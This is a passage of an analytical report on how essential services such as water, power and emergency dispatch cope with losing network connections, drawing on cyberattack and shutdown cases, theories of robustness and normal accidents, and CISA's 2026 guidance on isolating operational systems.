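In the same month, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days (Irish Times, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*). The Telegraph broke the story on 22 August and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian government. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson then confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator", but that the government has not formally blamed anyone.

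The plant went from full capacity to none, the worst result of any single operator here, but no one lost power. It was a "peaker", a plant that runs only when demand is high. Britain has dozens of them, and many run for only a few hours a week. If this one normally ran for five hours a week, to take an invented figure, it would have lost about three hours of generation in its four days out of action. The spokesperson said there was never a risk to the wider energy system, which is plausible.

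Officials have not named the plant or explained why it took four days to restart. It may have had no manual controls, or nobody on site who could use them. The owner may also have kept it off as a precaution while investigators worked, as Colonial Pipeline did when it stopped pumping fuel. If a plant's power isn't urgently needed, its owner has little reason to rush a manual restart. The case shows that a cyberattack can stop a British power plant for days, but it is weak evidence about whether that plant could have run offline if the country had badly needed it.

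An attack on several dozen such plants during a cold, still evening would be much more serious. The grid compensated for this one because the others were available. That backup is less dependable than it looks if many of the plants share a controller model or a maintenance contractor, as the American water towns did.

### What emergency services expect to do

A water plant that loses its controls can draw on its tanks for a while, but an ambulance dispatcher has no similar reserve. *Over-reliant and underprepared* (Connor, Crooks and Shandler, October 2026) examined how American emergency services would cope if they lost their networks. It drew on interviews with eight senior officials: three from fire departments, three from ambulance services and two from emergency management departments. Their agencies serve areas of about 200,000 to 10 million people.

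Each interview lasted about an hour. In the second half, the researchers took the official through a hypothetical terrorist attack. First the attackers make false reports to draw emergency crews away from the real targets. Then they flood the 911 line with fake calls so real callers can't get through. Finally they jam the radios at one of the scenes. The officials described what their agency would do, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

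All eight agencies had some plan for carrying on. Seven officials said their people knew how to work without the computer terminals in their vehicles or digital dispatch, and six said dispatchers could switch to pen and paper. Several had already dealt with failures of the 911 line or the radios. One recalled a natural disaster that knocked out nearly all communications, after which crews "just went out, found people, and rescued them".

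They were less ready for anything long or complicated. Four officials said they had considered some worst case, but only two had written procedures as a result. Only one agency had practised handling a technology failure during another emergency. One official described colleagues who were sure they would get through it somehow, but could not say where the plan was written down or what would happen if they were off that day.

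Three officials said newer staff had never learned the older methods. At one agency, ransomware had disabled the dispatch computers, and the official there doubted that any current dispatcher had ever used the card system they had replaced. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants. In these services, the last generation with manual experience is now retiring.

The agencies also shared some weaknesses that they could not fix. Between them they used 15 cloud programs for jobs such as staff rotas and stock control. Four of the eight had gone back to paper after the same ransomware attack on a supplier of staffing software. One of those four used old records that it had planned to destroy a couple of months later.

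Eight interviews can't establish how ready the country's emergency services are. The United States has more than 78,000 such agencies, and these eight were all in the West or the South, mostly in metropolitan areas. The study includes no police because the officers who replied to the researchers were reluctant to discuss their operations. It also recorded what senior officials said they would do, and a night shift would probably manage less. The officials' admissions are more convincing than their assurances, because they had little to gain from telling a stranger that their dispatchers couldn't use the cards.

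Connor and colleagues conclude that the agencies were generally ready for short failures but less ready for long ones. The agencies at least had plans, whereas in 2025 none of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout.

### Tonga without its cable

In 2022, Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, relied on a single undersea cable to Fiji for nearly all of its internet traffic. On 15 January, a huge volcanic eruption broke that cable and the one linking Tonga's own islands. For the first few days, most of what the rest of the world learned about conditions there came from satellite phones and photographs taken by military aircraft.

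Local calls on the main island came back within days because they did not need the international cable. Phone companies then used satellite links to restore some international calls and a slow, rationed internet service. A repair ship had to come from Papua New Guinea to replace a long stretch of cable, and the main island was properly reconnected on 22 February, after more than five weeks. Some outer islands waited about a year and a half for their own cable.

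Food and water depended on the internet much less than they would in Belgium or Canada. Many Tongans fish or grow food, many collect rainwater in tanks, and most were used to paying in cash. Cash was harder to get. Tongans who work abroad send home money worth roughly two fifths of the country's GDP, one of the highest shares in the world, and the shops and banks that pay it out need to communicate with other countries. So the disconnection disrupted families' incomes just when they needed to repair their houses.

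The harm done by the lost cable is hard to measure because the eruption also sent a tsunami over the coasts and spread ash over crops and the roofs used to collect rainwater. People would have needed help even with a perfect connection. Foreign ships and aircraft brought water, shelter and communications equipment. Australia and New Zealand could send theirs because their own networks were working.

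### Iran switches to its own network

Iran's government has disconnected the country on purpose, which affected far more people. During the war with Israel in June 2025, it cut nearly all traffic to the outside world for about a week. It did so again on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, and kept most people off the global internet for around three weeks. Another shutdown began with the American and Israeli attacks at the end of February and lasted even longer.

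Iran can do this because it has spent well over a decade building what it calls the National Information Network. Banks, government offices, hospitals, shops and Iranian messaging, taxi and map apps rely on computers inside the country. The authorities can close the few gateways to foreign networks and leave the domestic connections open. Because of sanctions, Visa and Mastercard do not operate in Iran, so its card payments had long run over a domestic system that works without foreign connections.

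The substitution was incomplete, and in January it was slow to start. The authorities also cut phone calls and text messages for the first few days. When the Associated Press reached people in Tehran on 13 January, they could phone abroad again and open approved Iranian websites, but text messages still did not work. Exporters, online sellers who relied on Instagram, programmers with foreign clients and students lost their livelihoods or their tools for weeks. Iran's communications minister put the cost at about 50 trillion rials a day, roughly $35 million at the market rate at the time, or a few percent of the country's daily output. The figure is only an estimate, and economists could not have collected good data in those weeks.

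The shutdown probably did more harm by cutting off information than by costing money. Security forces killed thousands of people during the January protests, and the shutdown kept families from finding out what had happened to their relatives and hid much of the killing from the rest of the world. A small minority of people got around the shutdown with smuggled satellite terminals.

Iran, a country of about 90 million people, could lose the global internet for weeks and its people could still pay for bread by card, because its shops and banks used Iranian phone companies and data centres. They still depended on these outside networks, so they were not running offline. A country whose hospitals keep their records with an American cloud company and whose shops take payments through a foreign processor could not quickly do the same. It would first have to build domestic replacements, and Iran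 needed years and a good deal of coercion to get people to use its own.

### Russia's lists of what must stay reachable

Since the spring of 2025, Russian authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet in whole regions, saying that Ukrainian drones use the mobile networks to navigate. Home broadband usually keeps working, but card terminals, cash machines and taxi apps have stopped because many of them use mobile data. Shops have asked customers for cash.

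In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development published a list of services that phone companies would keep reachable during the shutdowns. It included the government's portal for public services, the state payment system Mir, the websites of the president and government, the online voting platform, the big marketplaces Ozon and Wildberries, services from the technology company Yandex, the social network VK, and Max, a messenger the state has been promoting. Later versions added more banks, shops and transport services. To qualify, a service had to run on equipment inside Russia.

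The lists are a rare record of what a government thinks people can't do without. Payments, shopping, transport and government services are expected entries. The social network and the messenger are there at least partly for political reasons, since the state can monitor and censor them more easily than their foreign rivals. The lists therefore show what the government finds indispensable, which only partly overlaps with what its citizens need. The many later additions also suggest that officials did not know in advance what people would miss.

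Lists like these also tend to leave out equipment that uses mobile data without anybody looking at it, such as lorry trackers, lift alarms and the modems on water pumps, because they name websites and apps that people open on a phone. In a mobile shutdown like Russia's, the utilities attacked in the United States would have lost contact with many of their controllers even without hackers, and probably nobody would have thought to put a pumping station on the list.

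### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

Physical controls that still worked made the clearest difference. Ukraine's crews could restore power because the breakers had handles, and Plymouth and the New Jersey utilities could run by hand because their equipment still had working manual controls. Without such controls, skill and effort would not have helped much. Working equipment was not enough at Hydro, where the presses were all in order but the made-to-measure business nearly stopped because it lacked information about orders.

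The next factor is having people with manual experience, though the evidence for it is weaker. Hydro's retired staff and Ukraine's crews knew what to do, while some American dispatchers did not know their own agency's old card system. None of the cases compares two otherwise similar operators, one with such people and one without. Good written procedures can sometimes replace experience, as they did at the water plant hit by lightning.

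Losing the network was easier to manage in a small water system than in a large one. Braham has few pumps and a water tower that is large for its population, so a handful of people could deal with everything before anyone ran short. Clayton County serves well over a hundred times as many people, and the failure of one pump station there led to a boil-water notice. But small places depend more on others for repairs. Tonga has no cable ship of its own, and it took weeks for one to finish the repair there, while large countries might hire a ship in days.

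Storage capacity is only one reason short failures are easier to handle. Staff can work double shifts for three days but not for three months, and customers who forgive a late delivery this week may go elsewhere if deliveries are still late next month. The main exception is Ukraine, where staff operated switches by hand for months, but the work was unusually light once the power was back on.

All these operators and countries also had help from somewhere that was still working. This advantage is the hardest to judge, because it disappears when a failure is wide enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contractors in one state can restore 20 locked water systems a day and that each town has two days of water. If attackers hit 36 towns, the contractors finish before any town runs out. If the same attack hits 900 equally prepared towns, the contractors need 45 days and can restore only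 40 systems before the water runs out. The other 860 towns have to run their systems by hand or go without.

| Case | Help or supplies that it relied on | What a wide, long failure could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Crews with vehicles, fuel and phones; a national grid that was still running | Fuel and phones, and the supply of power to the substations |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Outside IT experts, and banks and hauliers that worked normally | Experts with time to spare, payments and transport |
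| Braham, 2026 | Two days of water and a usable backup | Chemical deliveries, and spare controllers if the backup did not work |
| UK power plant, 2026 | Other power stations | Those stations, if they share a weakness |
| Tonga, 2022 | Foreign satellites, ships and aid | Donors whose own networks work |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Domestic banks, data centres and phone networks | The domestic network itself |

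None of these cases also involves a rich economy losing both its own and the global networks for weeks. The closest is Spain and Portugal in April 2025, where most people had electricity again by the next morning. The single operators lost their controls while everyone around them stayed connected. Tonga lost its connection as a whole country, but it is small, and much of its food and water never depended on the internet. Iran is large and its shutdowns were long, but it kept a domestic network.

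## Whether automation makes services more or less resilient

Every case so far begins with a failure, which makes automation look worse than it is. Automatic switches clear a great many faults within a minute, and those faults never reach the news.

### What automation has improved

Suppose a branch falls on a power line that serves 2,000 customers. Without automation, a breaker at the substation cuts off all of them, and a crew drives along the line until it finds the branch. With automatic fault isolation, sensors locate the damaged stretch of line. Software opens the switches at both ends of that stretch and closes another to feed the remaining customers from a neighbouring line. Perhaps 200 customers have to wait for the crew.

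The US Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* examined 266 of these operations at five utilities in 2013 and 2014. Automation reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45% and the total minutes they went without it by up to 51%. These are maximums, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but the industry still quotes them.

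The switches also helped in at least one severe storm, which hit Chattanooga, Tennessee, in July 2012. The consultancy Nexant (2015) estimated that customers whose power returned automatically would otherwise have waited 16.8 hours on average. It valued the avoided outages at $23 million, nearly half the cost of the automation, excluding fibre-optic cable that was already in place. So automation can improve resilience as well as reliability.

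Water companies use automatic meters to find leaks. Few people use water at three in the morning, so a flow that stays high at that hour suggests a leak. If a buried pipe loses one litre a second, finding the leak after three days instead of 90 saves about 7,500 tonnes of water.

Automation also catches human errors. In many hospitals, nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving a dose. In a 2010 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Eric Poon and colleagues watched nurses give about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital. Apart from giving doses early or late, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without the scanners and 6.8% with them.

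During the pandemic, remote access kept a large part of the economy working. Surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis suggest that Americans worked from home on about 5% of paid workdays beforehand and about 60% in May 2020. Utilities could send most office staff home, but control-room operators were harder to spare, and New York's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live on site in trailers. A utility with an operator in every pumping station would have had many more people to protect from infection.

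### Ukraine moves its data abroad

Ukrainian law required certain government and private data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Such a rule helps a country keep working if it loses its foreign connections, but keeping it would have been disastrous in this war.

Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022) describes how Ukrainian institutions moved data to Amazon after Russia invaded. Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion to discuss bringing in Snowballs, rugged storage devices that hold up to 80 terabytes each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). The first devices flew from Dublin to Poland and reached Ukraine by that Sunday. By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had received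 more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of the population, moved 270 applications off 3,500 Ukrainian servers in less than 45 days.

Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* reports that Russia targeted a Ukrainian government data centre in an early cruise missile attack and aimed data-wiping malware at servers on government premises. The government kept operating from data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services, so they have an interest in presenting the story favourably, but it is still the best example of a country becoming more resilient by depending on outside infrastructure.

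Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) quotes Ukraine's digital minister as saying that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud". A missile could destroy a data centre in Dublin or Frankfurt, but the data was safer there because Russia was not bombing those cities and cloud companies could keep copies in several places.

Moving records abroad made Ukraine more dependent on its foreign connections, which kept working. It borders several friendly countries, so it had many cable routes, and it also had satellite terminals. If Tonga had moved its records abroad before its only international cable broke, they would have been safe but very hard to reach for five weeks. A country can guard against both losing its records and losing access to them by keeping one working copy at home and another abroad, but it has to pay for both. PrivatBank's head of IT said the bank intended to stay in the cloud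 after the war.

### Robust, yet fragile

Ukraine's data became safer from missiles but more vulnerable to a lost connection. Whether a service has become "more resilient" therefore depends on the disruption. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a specified set of disturbances. Reliability is then robustness to component failures, and a very reliable service may still be unable to withstand two weeks without a network.

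A model of forest fires suggests why a system can withstand common failures but remain vulnerable to rare ones. In the version in Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a forester plants trees on a grid and leaves some squares empty as firebreaks. A spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks usually land and wants the most trees left on average. The forester therefore puts most of the firebreaks there and leaves large unbroken blocks of trees where sparks are rare.

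An invented forest of 100 acres shows the effect. Nine sparks in ten land in the western half, and the forester can afford to divide the forest into eight patches. Ignoring the land taken up by the firebreaks, the losses are:

| Patches in the west and east | Average loss per fire | Loss if the spark lands in the east |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 12.5 acres | 12.5 acres |
| 5 and 3 | 10.7 acres | 16.7 acres |
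| 6 and 2 | 10 acres | 25 acres |

A forester who looks only at the average chooses the layout in the bottom row. An arsonist who knows that layout then sets a fire in the east and burns 25 acres, twice as many as would burn in the evenly divided forest.

In Carlson and Doyle's simulations, a well-designed forest had surviving trees on more than 90% of its squares, at densities where a randomly planted forest would mostly burn. But a single tree growing in a firebreak could let the fire through. Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in power grids, whose many connections and protective relays handle most disturbances but occasionally turn a small fault into an enormous blackout.

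The usual name for this pattern is "robust, yet fragile", and Alderson and Doyle consider automatic control its main source in complex systems. The controls that keep a system steady can do extreme damage if they fail or someone hijacks them. The Ukrainian grid companies had remote control so that one operator could work many breakers from a desk, and in 2015 intruders used it to open the breakers.

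Researchers disagree about how much of this fragility a designer could avoid. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, argue that robust yet fragile behaviour is "inevitably intertwined" with the highly structured internal design of such systems. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, object that the worst fires come from optimising only the average outcome. A forester who dislikes big losses would choose the middle row of the table, which loses 0.7 acres more on average but cuts the worst loss by a third. In the second paper's own simulation of a much larger forest, the strongest reported aversion to risk lowered the average yield only from 90.4% to 88.8% and made very large fires far rarer.

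Newman and colleagues warn that this protection could require giving up more performance in other models. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found that a broad class of networks cannot have both the best possible performance and the best possible robustness, so some trade-off is probably unavoidable. But a company can often gain a lot of protection by giving up a little performance, and many have never tried to measure the trade-off. The forest model can't be used to calculate it for a waterworks. The model doesn't even fit real forests very well. When the minimum size counted rises tenfold, fires become about 30 times rarer in the model but only about three times rarer in real forests.

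Some utilities also have a financial reason to focus on average reliability. The industry's standard classification separates major events from ordinary outages (Department of Energy, 2012), and many regulators exclude major events when they score a utility's reliability. In some American states, those scores affect what a utility earns (Marks, 2026). Such a utility can earn more by shortening ordinary outages, but the scores give it no reason to prepare for a major event such as a ten-day outage.

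### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar worry by studying accidents. His theory, which he summarises in *Accidents, Normal*, depends on two features of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that its designers did not foresee. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and nobody can delay them or easily find a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can take a class if one is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have an accident that nobody could have predicted, however careful its staff are.

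His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four small failures coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a new safety device, and operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced misleading readings, so the operators followed their training and made things worse. More than half of the core melted before somebody who had just arrived worked out what was wrong.

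Perrow thought such systems also need two incompatible kinds of management. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions require decisions by the operators closest to the equipment, whom remote control removes.

Automation tightens coupling when a company uses it to cut staff and stocks, as the supermarkets did. It can also loosen coupling. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes.

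In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) mainly criticize Perrow for sorting whole industries by complexity and coupling, when engineers choose how tightly to couple each system they design. They add that his categories are too vague to test and don't fit the accident rates. Airliners are in his most dangerous group but have an excellent safety record, while mining and manufacturing are in safer groups even though mines and oil refineries have many accidents. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the theory covers only a very small share of accidents. Perrow concedes that it doesn't cover Chernobyl or Bhopal, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

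These are serious objections to using the theory to predict accidents, but slack still matters. Braham's water tower held a two-day supply, which gave staff time to understand what had happened. That benefit doesn't depend on which category water supply belongs in.

### When the trade is worth making

Neither theory can settle whether a particular piece of automation is worth having, because that depends on how often the rare event happens.

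Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation saves a town's customers one hour of outage a year but lengthens a rare disconnection from one day to ten by removing the manual fallback. The nine extra days are 216 hours, so the town breaks even if the disconnection happens once in 216 years and is worse off if it happens more often. At once in 50 years, the longer disconnection adds an average of 216 ÷ 50 = 4.3 hours of outage a year. After subtracting the hour saved, the town is 3.3 hours a year worse off.

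Automation that also works in storms saves more hours. Suppose it saves each customer 16.8 hours in a severe storm, as it did for some customers in Chattanooga, and such a storm comes once in ten years. The total saving rises to about 2.7 hours a year, so the town's hours saved equal its hours lost if the disconnection happens about once in 80 years.

The calculation treats all hours as equally bad, which is wrong for water. A household can get through 240 separate hours without water by keeping a few full jugs, but during a ten-day outage toilets don't flush, hospitals struggle to provide dialysis, firefighters have no pressure in the hydrants, and some people drink water that makes them ill. If each hour of the ten-day outage is five times as bad as an ordinary hour without water, the difference between ten days and one becomes 5 × 240 − 24 = 1,176 ordinary hours. The town then loses if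 the yearly chance of the disconnection is above 1 in 1,176.

Storage makes the case for automation look even weaker. If a water tower were full, customers would not notice the pumps stopping for an hour, so automation that prevented the stoppage would not benefit them.

### The sceptics

Nobody knows how often a ten-day disconnection would happen, and sceptics think that people who worry about cyberattacks greatly exaggerate the danger. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects predictions made by the worriers. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said that with $1 million and 20 people he could "shut down America". Others later predicted a cyberattack at least as bad as the attacks of 11 September 2001. No attack of either kind has happened.

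Lawson finds an older version of the same mistake in the bombing theorists of the 1920s and 1930s, who thought modern cities were so interdependent that air raids would quickly cause panic and paralysis. Raids in the Second World War killed enormous numbers of people, but the cities kept functioning to a surprising degree. Within a day of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors had restored electricity to some areas, and bank employees were making payments from a shared branch.

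Studies of disasters support his view that panic is rare. When 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in August 2003, New Yorkers started directing traffic themselves within minutes. Even Perrow became more optimistic after the date change in 2000, which caused many computer failures around the world, but they stayed isolated. He concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought", though he also credited the huge effort to fix computers beforehand.

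Lawson is less convincing about harm. He wrote that few if any people died because of the 2003 blackout, but in 2012 Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths than expected during the blackout. Volunteers can direct traffic, but they can't power a home ventilator. Ten days without water could also be a disaster for a town even if everyone stayed calm.

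Lawson's examples are also either short or old. The 2003 blackout lasted about two days. The bombed cities of the 1940s had shops that took cash and workers used to running machines by hand, so their recovery is partly evidence for keeping cash and manual skills. Lawson might agree, since he recommends spending on repair crews, maintenance and local organisations that can act without waiting for orders.

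### What a quiet record can prove

Essential services have relied heavily on the internet for roughly 30 years. If a catastrophic disconnection had a 2% chance of happening each year, or once in 50 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. So even if the town in the example has made a bad trade, 30 years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below once in 216 years, we would need about 650 years without a catastrophe.

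Combining the records of many countries helps, but less than it seems to. Twenty countries over 30 years make 600 country-years, but if they all use the same software, one flaw could disconnect them all at once, so their years without an outage don't count as 600 independent tests.

Lawson anticipates this reply. The bombing theorists also insisted that a lack of collapses didn't prove cities could not collapse, and they dismissed New York's blackouts in the 1930s because no enemy had caused them. Anybody can defend any prediction this way. A short record leaves the probability of collapse uncertain but doesn't show that it is high.

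Near misses provide more information. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. According to Perrow, the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad if the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby had been different. The attacks on American water utilities in 2026 look similar. The attackers mostly did little harm, which is reassuring, but the number of controllers they reached suggests that getting in was not hard.

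The past record is a weaker guide to future risk now that AI systems can do much of the work of breaking into a network. Attacks that used to require a rare team of experts could become much easier to carry out. Defenders can use the same systems to find flaws first, but a small utility may take years to replace a controller after learning that it is unsafe. The 2026 water attacks don't show how much AI has changed the risk, because controllers that anyone can reach over the internet are easy targets even without AI.

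Such a change would matter if it pushed the risk past the break-even figure. If AI raised the chance of a ten-day disconnection from once in 1,000 years to once in 500, the town's automation would still be worthwhile on the simple count of hours. If it raised the chance from once in 300 years to once in 100, the town would want to restore its manual fallback.

AI could also cause failures without any attacker. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory to AI agents that act quickly inside already complex systems. He argues that companies and governments should expect regular accidents and judge AI by the benefits that remain after subtracting the losses from those accidents. Critics of Perrow would reply that how often accidents happen depends on how much slack engineers leave around the agents.

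### What to look for in a particular service

For a single service, some of the disagreement is about facts that its operator could check.

| What to check | Favours the automation | Favours restoring the old fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outages on record, including storms | Automated areas recovered sooner | Automated areas recovered later |
| What equipment does when it loses contact | It keeps running at safe settings | It stops or waits for commands |
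| Staff and hand controls since the automation | The company kept enough of both | The company cut them to pay for the automation |
| Stocks compared with the time needed for repairs | Stocks last longer | Stocks run out first |
| A trial without outside networks | The service keeps running throughout | Staff have to reconnect early |

The storm in Chattanooga is good evidence that the city's automated switches make service more resilient, at least while crews can also operate them by hand. The wastewater plant whose controller shut down when it stopped receiving commands fails the second check, and better screens would not have changed that. Results are probably mixed for most services. A utility might recover from storms faster than ever but still have nobody who could run its pumps by hand for a week. That utility should keep the automation and train some people to run the pumps without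 it.

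## Preparing essential services to run in isolation

Training people to run the pumps is part of a larger job that governments have started asking utilities to do. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asked operators of essential services to develop the ability to keep their services going through three months of isolation, and to rebuild their vital control systems quickly and completely if somebody damages them.

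In May 2026, the US agency CISA launched a programme modelled on this, also called CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the programme aims for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". On 28 July, the day after American water utilities began reporting attacks, the two agencies published a joint guide with the FBI and foreign partners (CISA, 2026). The guide covers how to isolate a system but sets no target duration.

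The steps in the joint guide are voluntary, although it uses the word "must" throughout. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* notes that CISA cannot force operators to take part.

The American Hospital Association (2026) describes isolation as a way to keep essential services running in an emergency instead of shutting them down completely. Colonial Pipeline might have kept pumping in 2021 if it could have isolated its control network and tracked whose fuel was where without its office computers.

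### The planning assumption

CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet, vendor and supplier connections will be unreliable, and that attackers "will have some access to the OT network". The main reason is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. American officials believe it has broken into utilities so that China could sabotage them during a war over Taiwan. CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* reports that many specialists assume other countries' hackers have found the same weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* adds that advanced AI is making attackers more capable.

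CISA wants utilities to plan for losing their phone lines while an intruder is in their control systems. The combination is much worse than either problem alone, because the utility can't call the company that installed the controls, as it normally would after an intrusion, and can't trust the controls, as it normally could during a phone outage. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on control-system security, describes the programme as being about what to do when cybersecurity fails, according to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026).

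The assumption that an intruder is already inside is surely wrong for some of the 50,000 small American water utilities, because a foreign government has little reason to break into all of them. But a utility usually can't tell whether it is a target. Planning for an intruder may waste some money, whereas being unprepared for a real one could leave a town without water.

### Six steps at one waterworks

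The joint guide sets out six steps. A hypothetical waterworks serves 40,000 people from one treatment plant and six distant wells, and normally delivers 10 million litres a day.

**The first step is to find the vital systems**, the smallest set that can deliver the service. The waterworks needs its well pumps, its chlorine dosing and the controllers for both, but it can do without billing and the customer app for a while. Vital systems also include supporting equipment such as backup power and cooling. Many operators would struggle with this step. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of infrastructure leaders could not see every device connected to their networks.

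**Step 2: find the critical customers and set a target.** The works lists the hospital, the fire service and a nearby army base, and works out how much water they need. A power company could supply the hospital and cut off a shopping centre, but a waterworks can't easily do the same because everyone in a district draws from the same pipes. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that water systems are not really built to favour particular customers. The works therefore sets a target for the whole town, say 6 million litres a day, and plans to ban garden watering and ask a drinks factory to stop production.

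The third step is to group systems by importance and exposure, and to give each group its own zone of the network. At a water plant, chlorine dosing goes in one zone, the operators' screens in another, and the archive of old readings in a third. An intruder who gets into the archive then still has to break through a barrier to reach the dosing controls.

**Step 4 is to map every connection.** The waterworks records who owns each link, what information it carries and how long the plant could run without it. The plant might manage for weeks without the vendor's remote log-in but only hours without the signal showing the level in the water tower. The map also has to include neighbours, because a power company or another water utility may rely on readings that stop when the waterworks disconnects.

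The fifth step is to create points where the control network can be disconnected from the office. The works buys separate network switches, a log-in server and a clock for the control network, so that it no longer shares these with the office. A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, can still send flow readings to the office while preventing anyone there from sending commands back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, because many programs expect a reply to each message and the diode blocks it.

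The six wells are the hardest part of the works to isolate because it reaches them through a phone company's network. The guide says full physical isolation may be impossible for an operator with scattered sites. It recommends treating the phone company's network as hostile and encrypting all traffic with separate devices at each end. Encryption stops an intruder from reading or changing the commands, but it doesn't help if the phone network fails, and CISA tells operators to assume that phone networks will be unreliable. So the works also needs controllers at the wells that can run without instructions, its own radio link, or enough people to drive between the wells.

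**Step 6 is to write and test a plan.** The guide includes a five-stage plan for a fictitious power transmission company. The second and third columns below adapt it to the waterworks.

| Stage | What the waterworks cuts | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote workers' access | On-call engineers' log-ins from home | Somebody drives in at night |
| 2. Remote access from within the company's premises | Control screens on office desks | Operators work from the control room |
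| 3. All links between office and plant | Automatic transfer of readings for bills and official reports | Staff copy readings by hand |
| 4. Less important links to other control systems | Live data shared with a neighbouring utility | Operators phone or radio each other |
| 5. Everything else | Links to the wells over the phone network | Well controllers run alone, and crews check them |

Managers decide in advance what will trigger each stage. A government warning might trigger the first, and malware on office computers might trigger the third. Deciding in advance helps because the early stages cause little disruption, while a manager who has to improvise in an emergency may wait too long for proof. Staff also keep a printed copy of the plan, since they may have to disconnect the network that stores it.

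After a service is disconnected, staff have to keep checking that no traffic is getting in or out, because somebody may plug a cable back in to send one file or forget about a modem. Isolated computers also miss security updates, so after three months they could be easier to attack than when they went offline. This makes reconnecting them one of the riskier steps.

Some services can't follow this plan because they are delivered online. CAF Bank, a British bank for charities, suspended online banking in the week of the guide's release because of a flaw in another company's software, and charities could not pay their staff (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*). The guide recommends that such operators strengthen the boundary around their vital systems and be able to rebuild them quickly.

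### The intruder who is already inside

Disconnecting a facility from the internet does not remove malware already in its control systems. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, worked without remote control inside a plant that had no internet connection. Industroyer 2, which attackers aimed at a Ukrainian substation in 2022, contained settings specific to its target. Similar malware could stay dormant in an isolated waterworks and open the wrong valve on a set date.

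Isolation still makes an attack harder. Intruders who lose their connection can't see what the operators are doing, change tactics or steal new passwords. In SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of all incidents at industrial organisations. Disconnecting in time would block that route, though not necessarily the others.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends the recovery half of the programme for cases where isolation is incomplete, where malicious code was in place before the systems were disconnected, or where nobody is confident that the intruder is gone. Staff replace or wipe the equipment and reload it from tested copies kept offline, rather than hunting for every trace of the malware.

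Staff need to isolate an infected system before they rebuild it. If they rebuild it while it is still connected, the intruder may return the same afternoon. Isolation alone does not remove the infection, so they still have to rebuild the system.

Rebuilding every controller at a waterworks takes time, so its operators need to know which ones to restore first. Suppose a waterworks has 60 controllers and four engineers working 12-hour days, and each controller takes one engineer three hours to wipe, reload and check. Restoring them all would take 180 hours of work, or nearly four days. If the town's tanks hold one day of water, they would run out long before the engineers finished. But if eight controllers are enough to pump and disinfect the water, the engineers could restore those in six hours.

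In a SANS survey, 22% of organisations reported an incident in the previous year, and nearly a fifth of the incidents took more than a month to fix. Many presumably didn't endanger the service, so staff had no reason to hurry.

Backups may also contain malware. The security company Dragos reported in 2025 that Volt Typhoon had spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Restoring an infected computer from a copy made in those months could have brought the malware back. A utility therefore needs old copies as well as recent ones, plus a record of every legitimate change made since the old copy. Few small utilities keep such records.

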